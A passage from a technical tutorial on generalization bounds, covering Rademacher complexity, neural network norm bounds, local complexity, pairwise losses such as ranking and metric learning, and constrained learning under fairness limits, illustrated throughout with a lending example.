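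These scores are rather restrictive, but the lender can loosen the restriction by using a logistic curve, which turns a score t into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Because the curve's slope is at most 1/4, the lender can allow BR = 4, which permits probabilities from 0.02 to 0.98, and still have a complexity of at most 0.01.

The lemma does not apply to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If the cut-off is 0.5, scores of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite decisions, so a change of 0.002 in the score changes the loss by 1. The ratio of the change in loss to the change in score grows without limit as the two scores approach the cut-off from opposite sides, so no finite G bounds it.

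A better proof could not extend the bound on the scores' complexity to the decisions. If a lender approves everyone with ⟨w, x⟩ > 0, halving all the weights halves the complexity of the scores but changes no decision. When there are at least m features and the m inputs are linearly independent, the decisions can match any string of signs, so their complexity is 1 however small B is. One alternative is to use the VC dimension. Another is to replace the jump with a steep slope, though a steeper slope makes the bound larger through G. Fairness measures that count approvals have the same problem, but those that average predicted probabilities do not.

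The lemma also assumes that each prediction is a single number. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) examines Lipschitz functions of many linear outputs. A number of examples proportional to G²B²/ε² is enough for a single output, but with many outputs the number needed can be exponential in that quantity, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

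### Mixtures of predictors

Some algorithms for constrained learning return a randomised mixture, which uses predictor h₁ with probability p₁, h₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Even two predictors have infinitely many mixtures, but these add nothing to the complexity. The expected loss of a mixture on an example is the weighted average of its members' losses, so

(1/m) · Σᵢ σᵢ · Σⱼ pⱼfⱼ(zᵢ) = Σⱼ pⱼ · [ (1/m) · Σᵢ σᵢfⱼ(zᵢ) ]

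The right-hand side is a weighted average of the members' correlations with the signs, so it cannot exceed the largest of those correlations. The convex hull of F, the set of all weighted averages of its members, therefore has the same complexity as F. This holds even for the 0-1 loss, because we average losses and never apply the contraction lemma.

The same rule bounds the complexity of linear predictors whose weights have absolute values summing to at most B, with d features that each lie in [−1,1]. This class is the convex hull of 2d predictors, each of which puts a weight of B or −B on one feature. By Massart's lemma, its complexity is at most B√(2 ln(2d)/m). With 1,000 features, B = 1 and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.039. The BR/√m bound could be as large as 0.32, because an input can have length √1000.

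Randomisation can also improve accuracy. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose training data an adversary has corrupted. If the adversary can replace a fraction η of the examples, any deterministic predictor may have an error rate of 2η, but a randomised one can get within ε of η. The paper's randomised predictor is a mixture of majority votes. The convex-hull rule covers the mixing but not the votes, because a majority vote applies a cut-off to an average.

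### Neural networks

A two-layer network computes Σⱼ vⱼφ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), where φ is a fixed function such as the ReLU, φ(t) = max(t, 0). Each term is a neuron with its own weight vector wⱼ and output weight vⱼ, and the number of neurons is the network's width.

The rules so far bound the network's complexity. If ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ B₁ and φ is the ReLU, a single neuron has complexity at most B₁R/√m, by the linear bound and contraction. If the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most B₂, the network is a mixture of neurons and their negatives, scaled by B₂. Including the negatives at most doubles the complexity, so the network's complexity is at most 2B₁B₂R/√m, regardless of its width.

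We should not expect a faster rate than 1/√m, because two ReLU neurons can reproduce a linear function: t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0). *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses the linear functions in a network class to bound the class's complexity from below.

For deeper networks, the norms of the layers multiply. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, use the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the product can be enormous. For example, a layer that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, so ten such layers have a product of 10¹⁰, even though their output is the same as their input. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bounds, which *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) also lists, use spectral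 norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input, which is 1 for each layer in this example.

Researchers have also reduced the explicit dependence on the depth L. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), this dependence is almost always at most linear in L, and in some cases at most proportional to √L, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) removes it for deep ReLU networks whose weights stay near their starting values. Earlier results of that kind typically contained a factor exponential in L. The norms may still grow with depth.

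The sharpest of these results for two layers comes from Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. Training usually moves the hidden weights only a short distance from their random starting values wⱼ⁰, so they measure that distance instead of the size of the weights:

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

For a network with one output, their bound on the gap has the form

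(‖v‖/m) · √( Σⱼ Σᵢ φ(⟨wⱼ⁰, xᵢ⟩)² ) + (κ/m) · √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² )

plus the usual sampling term, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of the random starting network and the second is the cost of training. Earlier bounds multiplied the total movement of the hidden weights by the length of v. If the output weights are all equal and training moves a single neuron, κ is smaller than that product by the square root of the width, which is a factor of 512 for a network with 262,144 neurons. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the complexity that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

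They trained networks of up to that width to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 images. The widest had about 268 million hidden weights. On this task and on one with photographs of aeroplanes and cars, their bound stayed below 1 even for networks with far more weights than examples. That is an achievement for networks of this size, but the loss cannot exceed 1, so a bound slightly below 1 guarantees very little.

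### Local Rademacher complexity

All the bounds above shrink as 1/√m. They take a supremum over the whole class, which includes bad predictors that ERM would almost never return. Local Rademacher complexity takes the supremum only over predictors close to the best one, which under some conditions improves the rate to nearly 1/m.

Suppose that h* is the best possible yes-or-no rule and that no applicant's probability of repayment is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bach shows that if another rule h disagrees with h* on an applicant whose probability of repayment is q, its expected error on that applicant is higher by |2q − 1|, which here is at least 0.2. If h disagrees with h* on a fraction p of applicants, its excess loss E = L(h) − L(h*) is therefore at least 0.2p. The two rules' losses differ only where the rules disagree, so the variance of the difference is at most p, and hence at most 5E. When h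 is nearly as good as h*, the difference therefore has little noise, which makes the two rules easy to compare.

Bernstein's inequality is a version of Hoeffding's that uses the variance. Applying it to N rules that include h*, and writing A for ln(N/δ)/m, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the rule chosen by ERM satisfies

E ≤ √(10 · E · A) + (2/3) · A

E appears on both sides, and solving for it gives E ≤ 11.3A, which is proportional to 1/m. The table compares this with the bound from Hoeffding's inequality for 1,000 rules at δ = 0.05.

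| Loans | Excess loss, by Hoeffding | Excess loss, using the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 0.00011 |

For infinite classes, let F now contain the differences between each predictor's loss and that of h*. The local complexity R(F; r) is the Rademacher complexity of the members of F whose mean square is at most r. If the mean square is at most a constant times the excess loss, then when the excess loss is small, we only need to consider members of F with a small mean square. This lowers the complexity, which tightens the bound on the excess loss. Repeating this argument reduces r until it is near r*, the value at which R(F; r*) = r*. Up to constants, r* then replaces the full complexity in the bound.

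If F lies in a d-dimensional space, we can rescale the coordinates and reuse the linear derivation with B = √r and an average squared input length of d. This gives R(F; r) ≤ √(dr/m), so r* is at most d/m. With d = 10 and m = 10,000, d/m is 0.001, whereas the bound on R(F; 1) is 0.032. *Localized Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2002) describes how to estimate local averages from data without knowing the class in advance.

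Allowing mixtures can increase local Rademacher complexity, because a mixture can have a small mean square even when none of its members does. For example, f and −f average to zero. *Some Local Measures of Complexity of Convex Hulls and Generalization Bounds* (Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) bounds the local complexity of a convex hull in terms of the original class.

The gap in repayment probabilities is a strong assumption for a lender, since many applicants may have roughly even odds of repaying. The squared loss doesn't need this assumption if predictions lie in [0,1] and H is convex, meaning that it contains all averages of its members. The mean square of the loss difference is then at most 4 times the excess loss, however noisy the repayments are.

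A fairness constraint does not benefit in the same way. Even for a single scorecard fixed in advance, the difference between two groups' average scores varies from sample to sample by an amount of order 1/√m, and a low loss does not reduce this variation. A learner could therefore approach the best loss at a rate of 1/m while its fairness was still uncertain by an amount of order 1/√m.

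## What changes when the loss compares two examples?

The losses so far score one prediction at a time. A pairwise loss scores two examples together, and the terms in its sample average are not independent. The main theorem still holds for such losses, but with half the sample size, because m loans yield only ⌊m/2⌋ independent pairs (m/2 rounded down).

### Ranking and metric learning

Write f(z, z′) for the loss of a predictor h on the examples z and z′, with values in [0,1]. The two averages become

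True loss: L(h) = the expected value of f(z, z′) when z and z′ are independent draws from D

Empirical loss: L̂(h) = (1/(m(m−1))) · Σ f(zᵢ, zⱼ), summing over all i ≠ j

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If swapping the two examples doesn't change the loss, this is the same as averaging over the m(m−1)/2 distinct pairs. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic.

Suppose that a lender can fund only some applicants and wants to start with the likeliest to repay. It then cares about the order of the scores and not their values. The ranking loss of a scorecard on two applicants is 1 if one repaid, the other defaulted and the defaulter has the higher score, and 0 otherwise. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, relate this loss to the AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality, which is the probability that a random repayer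 scores higher than a random defaulter. If a share p of applicants repay, then

AUC = 1 − L(h) / (2p(1−p))

When 90 per cent repay, the divisor is 0.18, so an error of 0.02 in the ranking loss becomes an error of 0.11 in the AUC.

In metric learning, the predictor measures the distance between two examples, which should be small if their labels agree and large if they differ. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the hinge loss in which a pair at distance t has loss t if the labels agree and max(0, 2 − t) if they differ. Capping t at 2 and halving the loss keeps it in [0,1].

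### Why the pairs are not independent

A sample of 1,000 loans contains 499,500 pairs. If the pairs were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the gap for a single scorecard to 0.0019 at the 95 per cent confidence level. But each loan appears in 999 of the pairs, so one unusual borrower affects 999 terms of the sum.

The number of pairs can be a misleading measure of how much information a sample contains. Let f(z, z′) be the share of the two loans that defaulted: 0, 1/2 or 1. Every loan appears in the same number of pairs, so the average of f over all pairs is exactly the sample's default rate, and forming pairs adds no information for this loss. If half of all loans default, the standard deviation of this rate is 0.016 with 1,000 loans. The average of 499,500 independent values of f, one for each pair, would have a standard deviation of 0.0005.

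### Keeping a matching

The simplest remedy is to discard most of the pairs. Let n = ⌊m/2⌋, and pair loan 1 with loan n+1, loan 2 with loan n+2, and so on. This is a matching: no loan appears in two pairs, so the n pairs are independent. (If m is odd, one loan is left over.) We can now treat each pair as a single example, and nothing in the proof of the main theorem needs to change. With L̂_M(h) for the average loss over the matching, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

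|L(h) − L̂_M(h)| ≤ 2Rₙ(F) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where Rₙ(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the pairwise losses on n independent pairs. With 1,000 loans at δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.061, compared with 0.043 for a loss on single examples.

The lender has to fix the matching without looking at the loans. If it chose the matching that made its favourite scorecard look best, the pairs would no longer be independent draws.

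Some datasets already consist of independent pairs. For example, developers of language models train reward models, which score answers, on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt. If each comparison has its own independently drawn prompt and answers, then m comparisons are m independent examples, and the ordinary bound applies with m rather than m/2. If a person instead ranks four answers to the same prompt and the developer extracts all six comparisons, these share answers, so one should average the loss over the six and use the number of prompts as the sample size.

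The same distinction matters in contrastive learning, which trains a model to place an example closer to another of its own class than to k examples from other classes. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, note that theorists usually assume independent groups of k + 2 examples, while practitioners build groups from one pool and reuse examples. Independent groups cannot share examples, so a pool of N yields at most N/(k + 2) of them. In an earlier analysis of reused examples, the required sample size grew in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest class. In Nong and Ledent's analysis, it grows in proportion to the larger of k and the number of classes, up to logarithmic factors.

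### Keeping every pair

Four loans have six pairs and three matchings: {12, 34}, {13, 24} and {14, 23}. Each pair belongs to exactly one matching, so the average over the six pairs equals the average of the three matching averages. Hoeffding's identity extends this to any m by averaging over all m! orderings π of the sample:

L̂(h) = (1/m!) · Σ_π [ (1/n) · Σᵢ f(z_π(i), z_π(n+i)) ]

For any position i and two different loans j and k, exactly (m−2)! of the m! orderings put loan j in position i and loan k in position n+i. Each ordered pair therefore has weight (m−2)!/m! = 1/(m(m−1)), the same weight as in L̂(h).

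The bracket is the average loss over one matching, which we write L̂_π(h). The expected largest gap is then

E[ sup over h of (L(h) − L̂(h)) ] ≤ (1/m!) · Σ_π E[ sup over h of (L(h) − L̂_π(h)) ] ≤ 2Rₙ(F)

The first inequality holds because the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. For the second, reordering independent draws from one population doesn't change their joint distribution, so all m! expectations are equal. Each is the expected largest gap for n independent pairs, which symmetrisation bounds by 2Rₙ(F).

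We also need to show that the largest gap stays near its mean. Replacing one loan changes m−1 of the m(m−1)/2 pairs, so it moves L̂(h) by at most 2/m. Applying McDiarmid's inequality directly gives a sampling term of √(2 ln(2/δ)/m), or 0.086 with 1,000 loans. This is worse than what we get from a matching. A lemma by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis avoids the loss by using Hoeffding's identity inside the exponential. Let Δ be the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) and Δ_M the same for one matching. Because the exponential function is convex and increasing, for any s > 0

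E[exp(sΔ)] ≤ E[exp(sΔ_M)] ≤ exp( s · E[Δ_M] + s²/(8n) )

The second step is the bound from the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, with n independent pairs in place of m loans. Markov's inequality then finishes the argument as before. The result is the matching bound again, now for the average over all pairs:

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ 2Rₙ(F) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

ERM on all pairs therefore has a true loss within 2Rₙ(F) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of the best in the class. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis state a version with larger constants, and they acknowledge that a learner that split its sample into disjoint pairs would have the same bound.

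### The complexity of differences

Ranking losses depend on the predictions only through the difference h(x) − h(x′), and so do comparisons of how a lender treats two similar people. Let G be the class of all such differences for h in H. On n independent pairs (xᵢ, x′ᵢ),

Rₙ(G) = E[ sup over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ( h(xᵢ) − h(x′ᵢ) ) ]

≤ E[ sup over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ] + E[ sup over h of (1/n) · Σ (−σᵢ)h(x′ᵢ) ] = 2Rₙ(H)

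As in symmetrisation, we bound the supremum of the sum by taking the supremum over predictors separately for each half. The two suprema have the same expected value, so the class of differences has at most twice the complexity of H, measured on n points.

We cannot improve the factor of 2 in general. If all inputs are distinct and H can produce every pattern of +1 and −1, then Rₙ(H) = 1 and the differences can take the values ±2 in any pattern of signs, so Rₙ(G) = 2. The lemma can also be very loose. For example, constant predictors have positive complexity, but their differences are all zero.

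Linear predictors lie in between. Since h(x) − h(x′) = ⟨w, x − x′⟩, we can repeat the linear derivation with x − x′ as the input. For independent x and x′, the average squared length of x − x′ is at most twice that of x, so

Rₙ(G) ≤ √2 · BR/√n

Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans and linear scores with B = R = 1, and replaces the ranking loss with a ramp. When one applicant repaid and the other defaulted, the loss is 1 if the repayer's score is no higher than the defaulter's, 0 if it is higher by at least 1, and falls linearly in between. The ramp is Lipschitz with constant 1 in the score difference, so the contraction lemma bounds the complexity by √2/√5000 = 0.02. Every gap is then at most 0.04 + 0.019, or about 0.059. The general lemma would give 0.076, and the corresponding bound for a loss on single examples was 0.034.

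The contraction lemma doesn't apply to the original ranking loss because that loss jumps when two scores change order. We can use the VC dimension instead. A linear scorecard with ten features ranks two applicants by the sign of ⟨w, x − x′⟩, and such rules have VC dimension 10. With 10,000 loans, Sauer's and Massart's lemmas then bound the gap by about 0.19.

For metric learning, a common choice is the squared distance (x − x′)ᵀA(x − x′), where the matrix A sets the weights of the features and their combinations. This distance is linear in A, with the products of the entries of x − x′ as inputs. If A has Frobenius norm at most B and no two examples are more than 1 apart, the complexity is at most B/√n. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, but ordinary Euclidean distance corresponds to the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is the square root of that number. With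 100 features, a class containing Euclidean distance therefore needs B = 10. For 10,000 examples, the complexity bound is then 0.14, and the gap for the capped and halved hinge loss is at most about 0.16.

### Lower variance, and how many pairs to use

The bounds are the same for a matching and for all pairs, but the estimates are not equally accurate. For a fixed predictor, let v be the variance of f(z, z′), and let v₁ be the variance of its average over z′ when z is held fixed. The empirical loss has variance

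Matching: 2v/m (for even m)

All pairs: 4v₁/m + 2(v − 2v₁)/(m(m−1))

*On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) gives the second formula. Because v is always at least 2v₁, using all pairs never increases the variance. In the default-rate example, v = 2v₁, so using all pairs does not reduce it either, and for an even number of loans both methods return the sample default rate.

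Ranking usually does benefit from using all pairs. Suppose that half of all borrowers default and that a scorecard assigns scores at random, so its true ranking loss is 1/4 and v = 3/16. If a borrower repaid and has a score above a share u of all scores, a random second borrower defaults with probability 1/2 and has a higher score with probability 1 − u, so the first borrower's average loss is (1 − u)/2. For a borrower who defaulted, it is u/2. Both averages are uniform between 0 and 1/2, so their variance, v₁, is 1/48. A matching therefore gives about 4.5 times the variance of all pairs, and a lender using one would need about 4,500 loans to estimate the loss as accurately as with all pairs from 1,000 loans.

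Using all pairs takes a lot of computation, though, because 10,000 loans form about 50 million pairs and the lender has to evaluate them for every scorecard it considers. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (Clémençon, Bellet and Colin, 2015) shows that randomly drawing a number of pairs proportional to m is enough to keep the 1/√m rate. Once the sample is fixed, random draws from its pairs are independent, so we can treat the set of all pairs as a population and apply the main theorem to the draws. With B draws, the sampling term for this extra step is √(ln(2/δ)/2B), which has the same order as the error from the sample itself when B is proportional to m.

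The table gives the standard deviation of the random scorecard's empirical ranking loss for a lender with 1,000 loans.

| Pairs used | Number of pairs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs among 45 of the loans | 990 | 0.045 |
| 500 pairs drawn at random | 500 | 0.021 |
| A matching | 500 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 pairs drawn at random | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 pairs drawn at random | 10,000 | 0.010 |
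| All pairs | 499,500 | 0.009 |

Drawing 2 per cent of the pairs is nearly as accurate as using them all. Using all the pairs from 45 loans is much less accurate than drawing a similar number of pairs from the whole sample, because the result depends on just 45 borrowers.

In *Doing well with less!*, Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026) found the same pattern on real data. For the same expected number of pairs, the variance from sampling individuals was 42 times larger than from sampling pairs uniformly on a film-ranking task, and 77 times larger on 13,233 photographs of faces, which form over 87 million pairs. They also proved that a good scheme for sampling pairs is better than any scheme that selects individuals independently.

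Their method draws a pair more often if an easily computed proxy indicates that its loss is large, then divides the loss by the probability of drawing the pair, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The benefit depends on the proxy. In fixed-size samples, the variance fell by a factor of 105 on an artificial task where the proxy's correlation with the loss was 0.97, but only by a factor of 2.5 on the faces, where the correlation was 0.16. When the model was trained on hard pairs without the correction, its loss plateaued above the level that the corrected methods approached.

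All these bounds assume that the loss has a known maximum. Nong and Ledent study losses that can be arbitrarily large but have finite variance. They divide the randomly drawn pairs into groups, average each group, and take the median of the averages. The error of this estimate shrinks as 1/√m, faster than the m^(−1/4) rate that a direct use of McDiarmid's inequality had given.

### When all pairs give a faster rate

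The lower variance can also improve the rate at which ERM approaches the best possible ranking. Let q(z, z′) be the loss of a ranking rule on a pair minus the loss of the best possible rule, and let Λ be its expected value, the excess loss. Let g(z) be the average of q(z, z′) over z′, minus Λ. The Hoeffding decomposition writes the average of q over all pairs in the sample as

Λ + (2/m) · Σ g(zᵢ) + W

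The middle term is an average of independent terms. The remainder W has variance of order 1/m², so it quickly becomes negligible as m grows. The noise in comparing two rankings therefore depends mainly on the variance of g, which can be much smaller than the variance of q.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis assume that for some constants c and α between 0 and 1, every rule in the class satisfies Var(g) ≤ c · Λ^α. If the class has VC dimension V and contains the best possible ranking, the excess loss of ERM is then at most a constant times

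( V · ln(m/δ) / m )^(1/(2−α))

At α = 0 this is the usual 1/√m rate, up to the logarithm, and at α = 1 it is close to 1/m. If the class doesn't contain the best ranking, the bound also includes twice the approximation error, so a fast rate helps only when that error is small.

The condition holds with α = 1 and c = 4 for a lender whose applicants' repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an applicant x, let s(x) be the share of other applicants whom a ranking puts on the wrong side of x. Each misordered pair contributes the difference between the two repayment probabilities to the average Λ. For a given share s, the contribution is smallest when x is confused with the applicants closest to it, at most s/2 away on either side, which gives s²/4. Hence Λ is at least a quarter of the average of s(x)². The average of q over z′ is at most s(x) in size, so Var(g) is at most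 the average of s(x)², and therefore at most 4Λ. If the probabilities are less evenly spread but have a density of at most b, the same argument gives c = 4b. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis use a different proof to obtain the condition for every α below 1 when the density is bounded.

With a matching, the relevant variance is that of q itself. The same argument bounds this variance only by the average of s(x), and so by 2√Λ, which corresponds to α = 1/2 and a rate of about m^(−2/3). Suppose a ranking is correct except that it reverses the order within each percentage point of repayment probability. It misorders 1 per cent of pairs, but its excess loss is only 0.00003. The variance of q is about 0.003, while the variance of g is at most 0.0001. For V = 10 and m = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate is 0.032 for α = 0, 0.010 for α = 1/2 and 0.001 for α = 1.

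The fast rate for yes-or-no decisions in the previous section required a gap in the repayment probabilities around 0.5. Ranking only requires that the probabilities do not cluster too tightly.

Therezien and colleagues obtain a similar result for pairwise quantile regression, which predicts, say, the 95th percentile of a similarity score between two photographs from facts such as the ages of the people in them. They show that the excess loss of ERM is at most of order ln(m)/m, assuming that the class has finite VC dimension and contains the true quantile function, and that the density of the score near the quantile stays above a positive constant. Under these assumptions, as in ranking, the variance of g is at most a constant times the excess loss.

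They stress that the improvement does not come from having m² pairs instead of m examples. The empirical loss of a fixed predictor still fluctuates by order 1/√m, so a pairwise constraint has the same slower rate as a constraint on single examples.

### Bounds for a particular algorithm

Uniform convergence bounds the generalization gap for every predictor in the class, but *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning* (Lei, Ledent and Kloft, 2020) bounds it only for the predictor that the algorithm returns. An algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if replacing one of the m training examples changes the loss on any pair by at most γ. With high probability, the gap is then at most of order γ · ln m + 1/√m. Earlier bounds for pairwise losses had γ√m in place of γ · ln m. In regularised learning, theory recommends a penalty on large weights that makes γ about 1/√m. The earlier bounds then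 do not shrink as m grows, while the new one shrinks as ln(m)/√m.

Stability bounds do not depend on the number of features or the size of the class, whereas Lei, Ledent and Kloft report that uniform convergence bounds for ranking and metric learning generally grow with the square root of the number of features. But uniform convergence also works for non-convex problems, where stability requires such small training steps that optimisation becomes very slow. The stability bound also has large constants. With 10,000 examples, a loss of at most 1, γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.7, which is vacuous.

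Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, extend this approach to stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after looking at one randomly drawn pair at a time. They allow the algorithm to choose pairs with probabilities that depend on the data, for instance by favouring pairs with large losses. Their bound is of the PAC-Bayes type, which means that it compares a distribution Q chosen using the data with a distribution P fixed beforehand. P draws every pair with equal probability, and Q is the distribution the algorithm actually uses. For convex, smooth losses and about m training steps, the gap is at most of order

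( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / √m

up to logarithmic factors. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

The rate is 1/√m only if this divergence stays bounded, but it accumulates over training steps. Suppose an algorithm uses the data to select half of the pairs and then draws only from those. Each step adds ln 2, or about 0.69, so after 10,000 steps the divergence is about 6,900. Dividing by √10,000 gives a bound of about 69, before constants, on a loss that cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only if the sampling probabilities stay very close to uniform or differ from uniform in only a few steps.

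## Does minimising loss under an empirical constraint carry over to the population?

It does if the learner allows a little slack in the empirical constraint. Uniform convergence keeps the chosen predictor's true loss and true unfairness close to their sample values. But sampling error can make the best predictor fail the empirical constraint, and without slack this may happen half the time, however large the sample.

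### Two transfers

Let U(h), the unfairness of h, be the population average that the constraint limits, and let Û(h) be the same average on the sample. The lender wants U(h) ≤ c, and constrained ERM checks that Û(h) ≤ t, where t is the sample limit. We write ĥ for the predictor it returns.

The set of predictors that pass depends on the sample, and the main theorem requires a class fixed in advance. However, everything in the random set also belongs to H, which is fixed, so a bound that holds for all of H covers whichever predictor the learner picks. We apply the theorem to H once for the loss and once for the unfairness, each with failure probability δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

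|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε and |U(h) − Û(h)| ≤ η

The output's unfairness then carries over from the sample to the population:

U(ĥ) ≤ Û(ĥ) + η ≤ t + η

The loss guarantee needs a transfer in the opposite direction, because ĥ is only sure to have a lower empirical loss than another predictor if that predictor passed the check too. Let h′ be a comparator with U(h′) ≤ t − η. Then Û(h′) ≤ U(h′) + η ≤ t, so h′ passes, and

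L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h′) + ε ≤ L(h′) + 2ε

So the output's true unfairness is at most t + η, and its true loss is within 2ε of that of the best predictor whose true unfairness is at most t − η.

The constraint usually reduces the complexity only a little, even though ĥ has to lie in the smaller class of predictors with U(h) ≤ t + η. For linear scores, limiting the difference between two groups' average scores restricts the weights in only one direction, that of the difference between the groups' average inputs.

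### Tightening or loosening the limit

The lender can still choose t. The algorithm is the same in every row of this table, but the guarantee is different.

| Sample limit t | Output's true unfairness is at most | Comparator's true unfairness is at most |
|---|---|---|
| c + η (loosened) | c + 2η | c |
| c (no slack) | c + η | c − η |
| c − η (tightened) | c | c − 2η |

Suppose c = 0.05 and η = 0.01. A loosened learner is guaranteed to nearly match the accuracy of every predictor that meets the true limit, but its own unfairness may be as high as 0.07. A tightened learner stays within 0.05, but it is not guaranteed to match the accuracy of predictors with unfairness between 0.03 and 0.05, which may be the most accurate.

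Donini, Oneto and colleagues, in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, loosen the fairness limit by the sum of the two groups' gap bounds. Their learned predictor's loss exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most twice the uniform gap, and its unfairness exceeds the original limit by at most twice the sum of the two groups' gap bounds. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, also loosen the limit, using the Rademacher complexity of the class to decide by how much.

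Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, treat fairness as a hard requirement that a regulator might impose. Their definition of a fair learner therefore matches the tightened row, because the output must meet the stated fairness level in the population, while the comparator must meet a stricter one.

Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, tighten the empirical constraint for a similar reason. Neyman–Pearson classification caps one kind of error and minimises the other. For example, a lender might approve at most 5 per cent of the applicants who would default, while rejecting as few good borrowers as possible. They object that earlier work, by loosening the cap, only kept the error below a higher level than the user specified.

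Loosening the constraint can also give the learner a lower true loss than any predictor that meets the limit, because the learner can choose one that breaks the limit slightly. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, count this as a failure because their definition requires the learner's loss to be close to the constrained optimum, whether above or below it. A lender that used this learner's loss to estimate how much the fairness limit increases loss might underestimate the increase.

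### What happens without slack

Suppose H contains just two predictors. Predictor A has a loss of 0.1, and its average scores for two groups differ by exactly the limit, 0.05. Predictor B gives everyone a score of 0.5, so its loss is 0.5 and its unfairness is 0. A is the best predictor that meets the limit.

If A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group and the groups are the same size, the sample difference has a standard deviation of 0.006 with 10,000 loans. It is above 0.05 in about half of all samples, and the lender then chooses B instead of A. With a million loans, the standard deviation is 0.0006, but the sample difference is still centred on 0.05, so the lender still rejects A about half the time. Averaged over samples, the true loss of the lender's choice is about 0.3 in both cases.

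Loosening the limit by two standard deviations lets A pass in about 98 per cent of samples and lowers the average loss to 0.11. Tightening it by the same amount rejects A in about 98 per cent of samples and raises the average loss to 0.49. Uniform convergence holds throughout, and every sample average is close to its true value. But A is exactly at the limit, where any error in the wrong direction excludes it.

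Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) state in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that constrained ERM without slack works for every class that is learnable without constraints. They correctly show that the output's feasibility carries over from the sample to the population, but they infer near-optimal loss directly from uniform convergence, without checking that the comparator satisfies the constraint on the sample. Predictors A and B are a counterexample. Loosening the limit repairs the result, because their definition allows a small violation and only bounds the loss from above.

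Chamon and colleagues later gave an example in which constrained ERM fails almost surely, rather than half the time. The better of two predictors has a loss of 1/16 and meets two constraints exactly at their limits. The sampling errors in the two constraints come from the same random number with opposite signs, so whenever this predictor passes one constraint, it fails the other. The worse predictor, with a loss of 1/8, always passes both, so the learner returns it at every sample size. They also point out that strict constraints can leave no predictor feasible on the sample even when some are feasible in the population. A lender limiting group differences can avoid this by including a constant predictor in H, since it passes on any sample.

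If a constraint must hold for almost every individual example, and not just on average, any predictor that satisfies it in the population also satisfies it on the sample with probability 1. The comparator therefore satisfies the empirical constraint without any slack, and Boero and colleagues use this to bound the learner's loss.

### How many examples are enough?

As in ordinary ERM, the comparator needs only Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor, here for its unfairness as well as its loss. This lets us loosen the limit by less than η. Suppose that the loss and the constrained quantity both lie in [0,1] and are Lipschitz with constant G in the prediction. Let h* be the best predictor with U(h) ≤ c, and set

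s = √( ln(4/δ) / 2m ) and t = c + s

Four things can go wrong: ĥ may look too accurate or too fair on the sample, and h* may look too inaccurate or too unfair. We allow each a probability of δ/4. By the main theorem and the contraction lemma, ĥ's loss and unfairness are each at most 2G·R(H) + s above their sample values. Adding the error for h* in the loss, and the slack in the constraint, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

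L(ĥ) ≤ L(h*) + 2G·R(H) + 2s

U(ĥ) ≤ c + 2G·R(H) + 2s

Now suppose R(H) ≤ r/√m, as for linear predictors with r = BR. If the lender tolerates an excess loss of a and a violation of b, it is enough to have

m ≥ ( 2Gr + √(2 ln(4/δ)) )² / min(a, b)²

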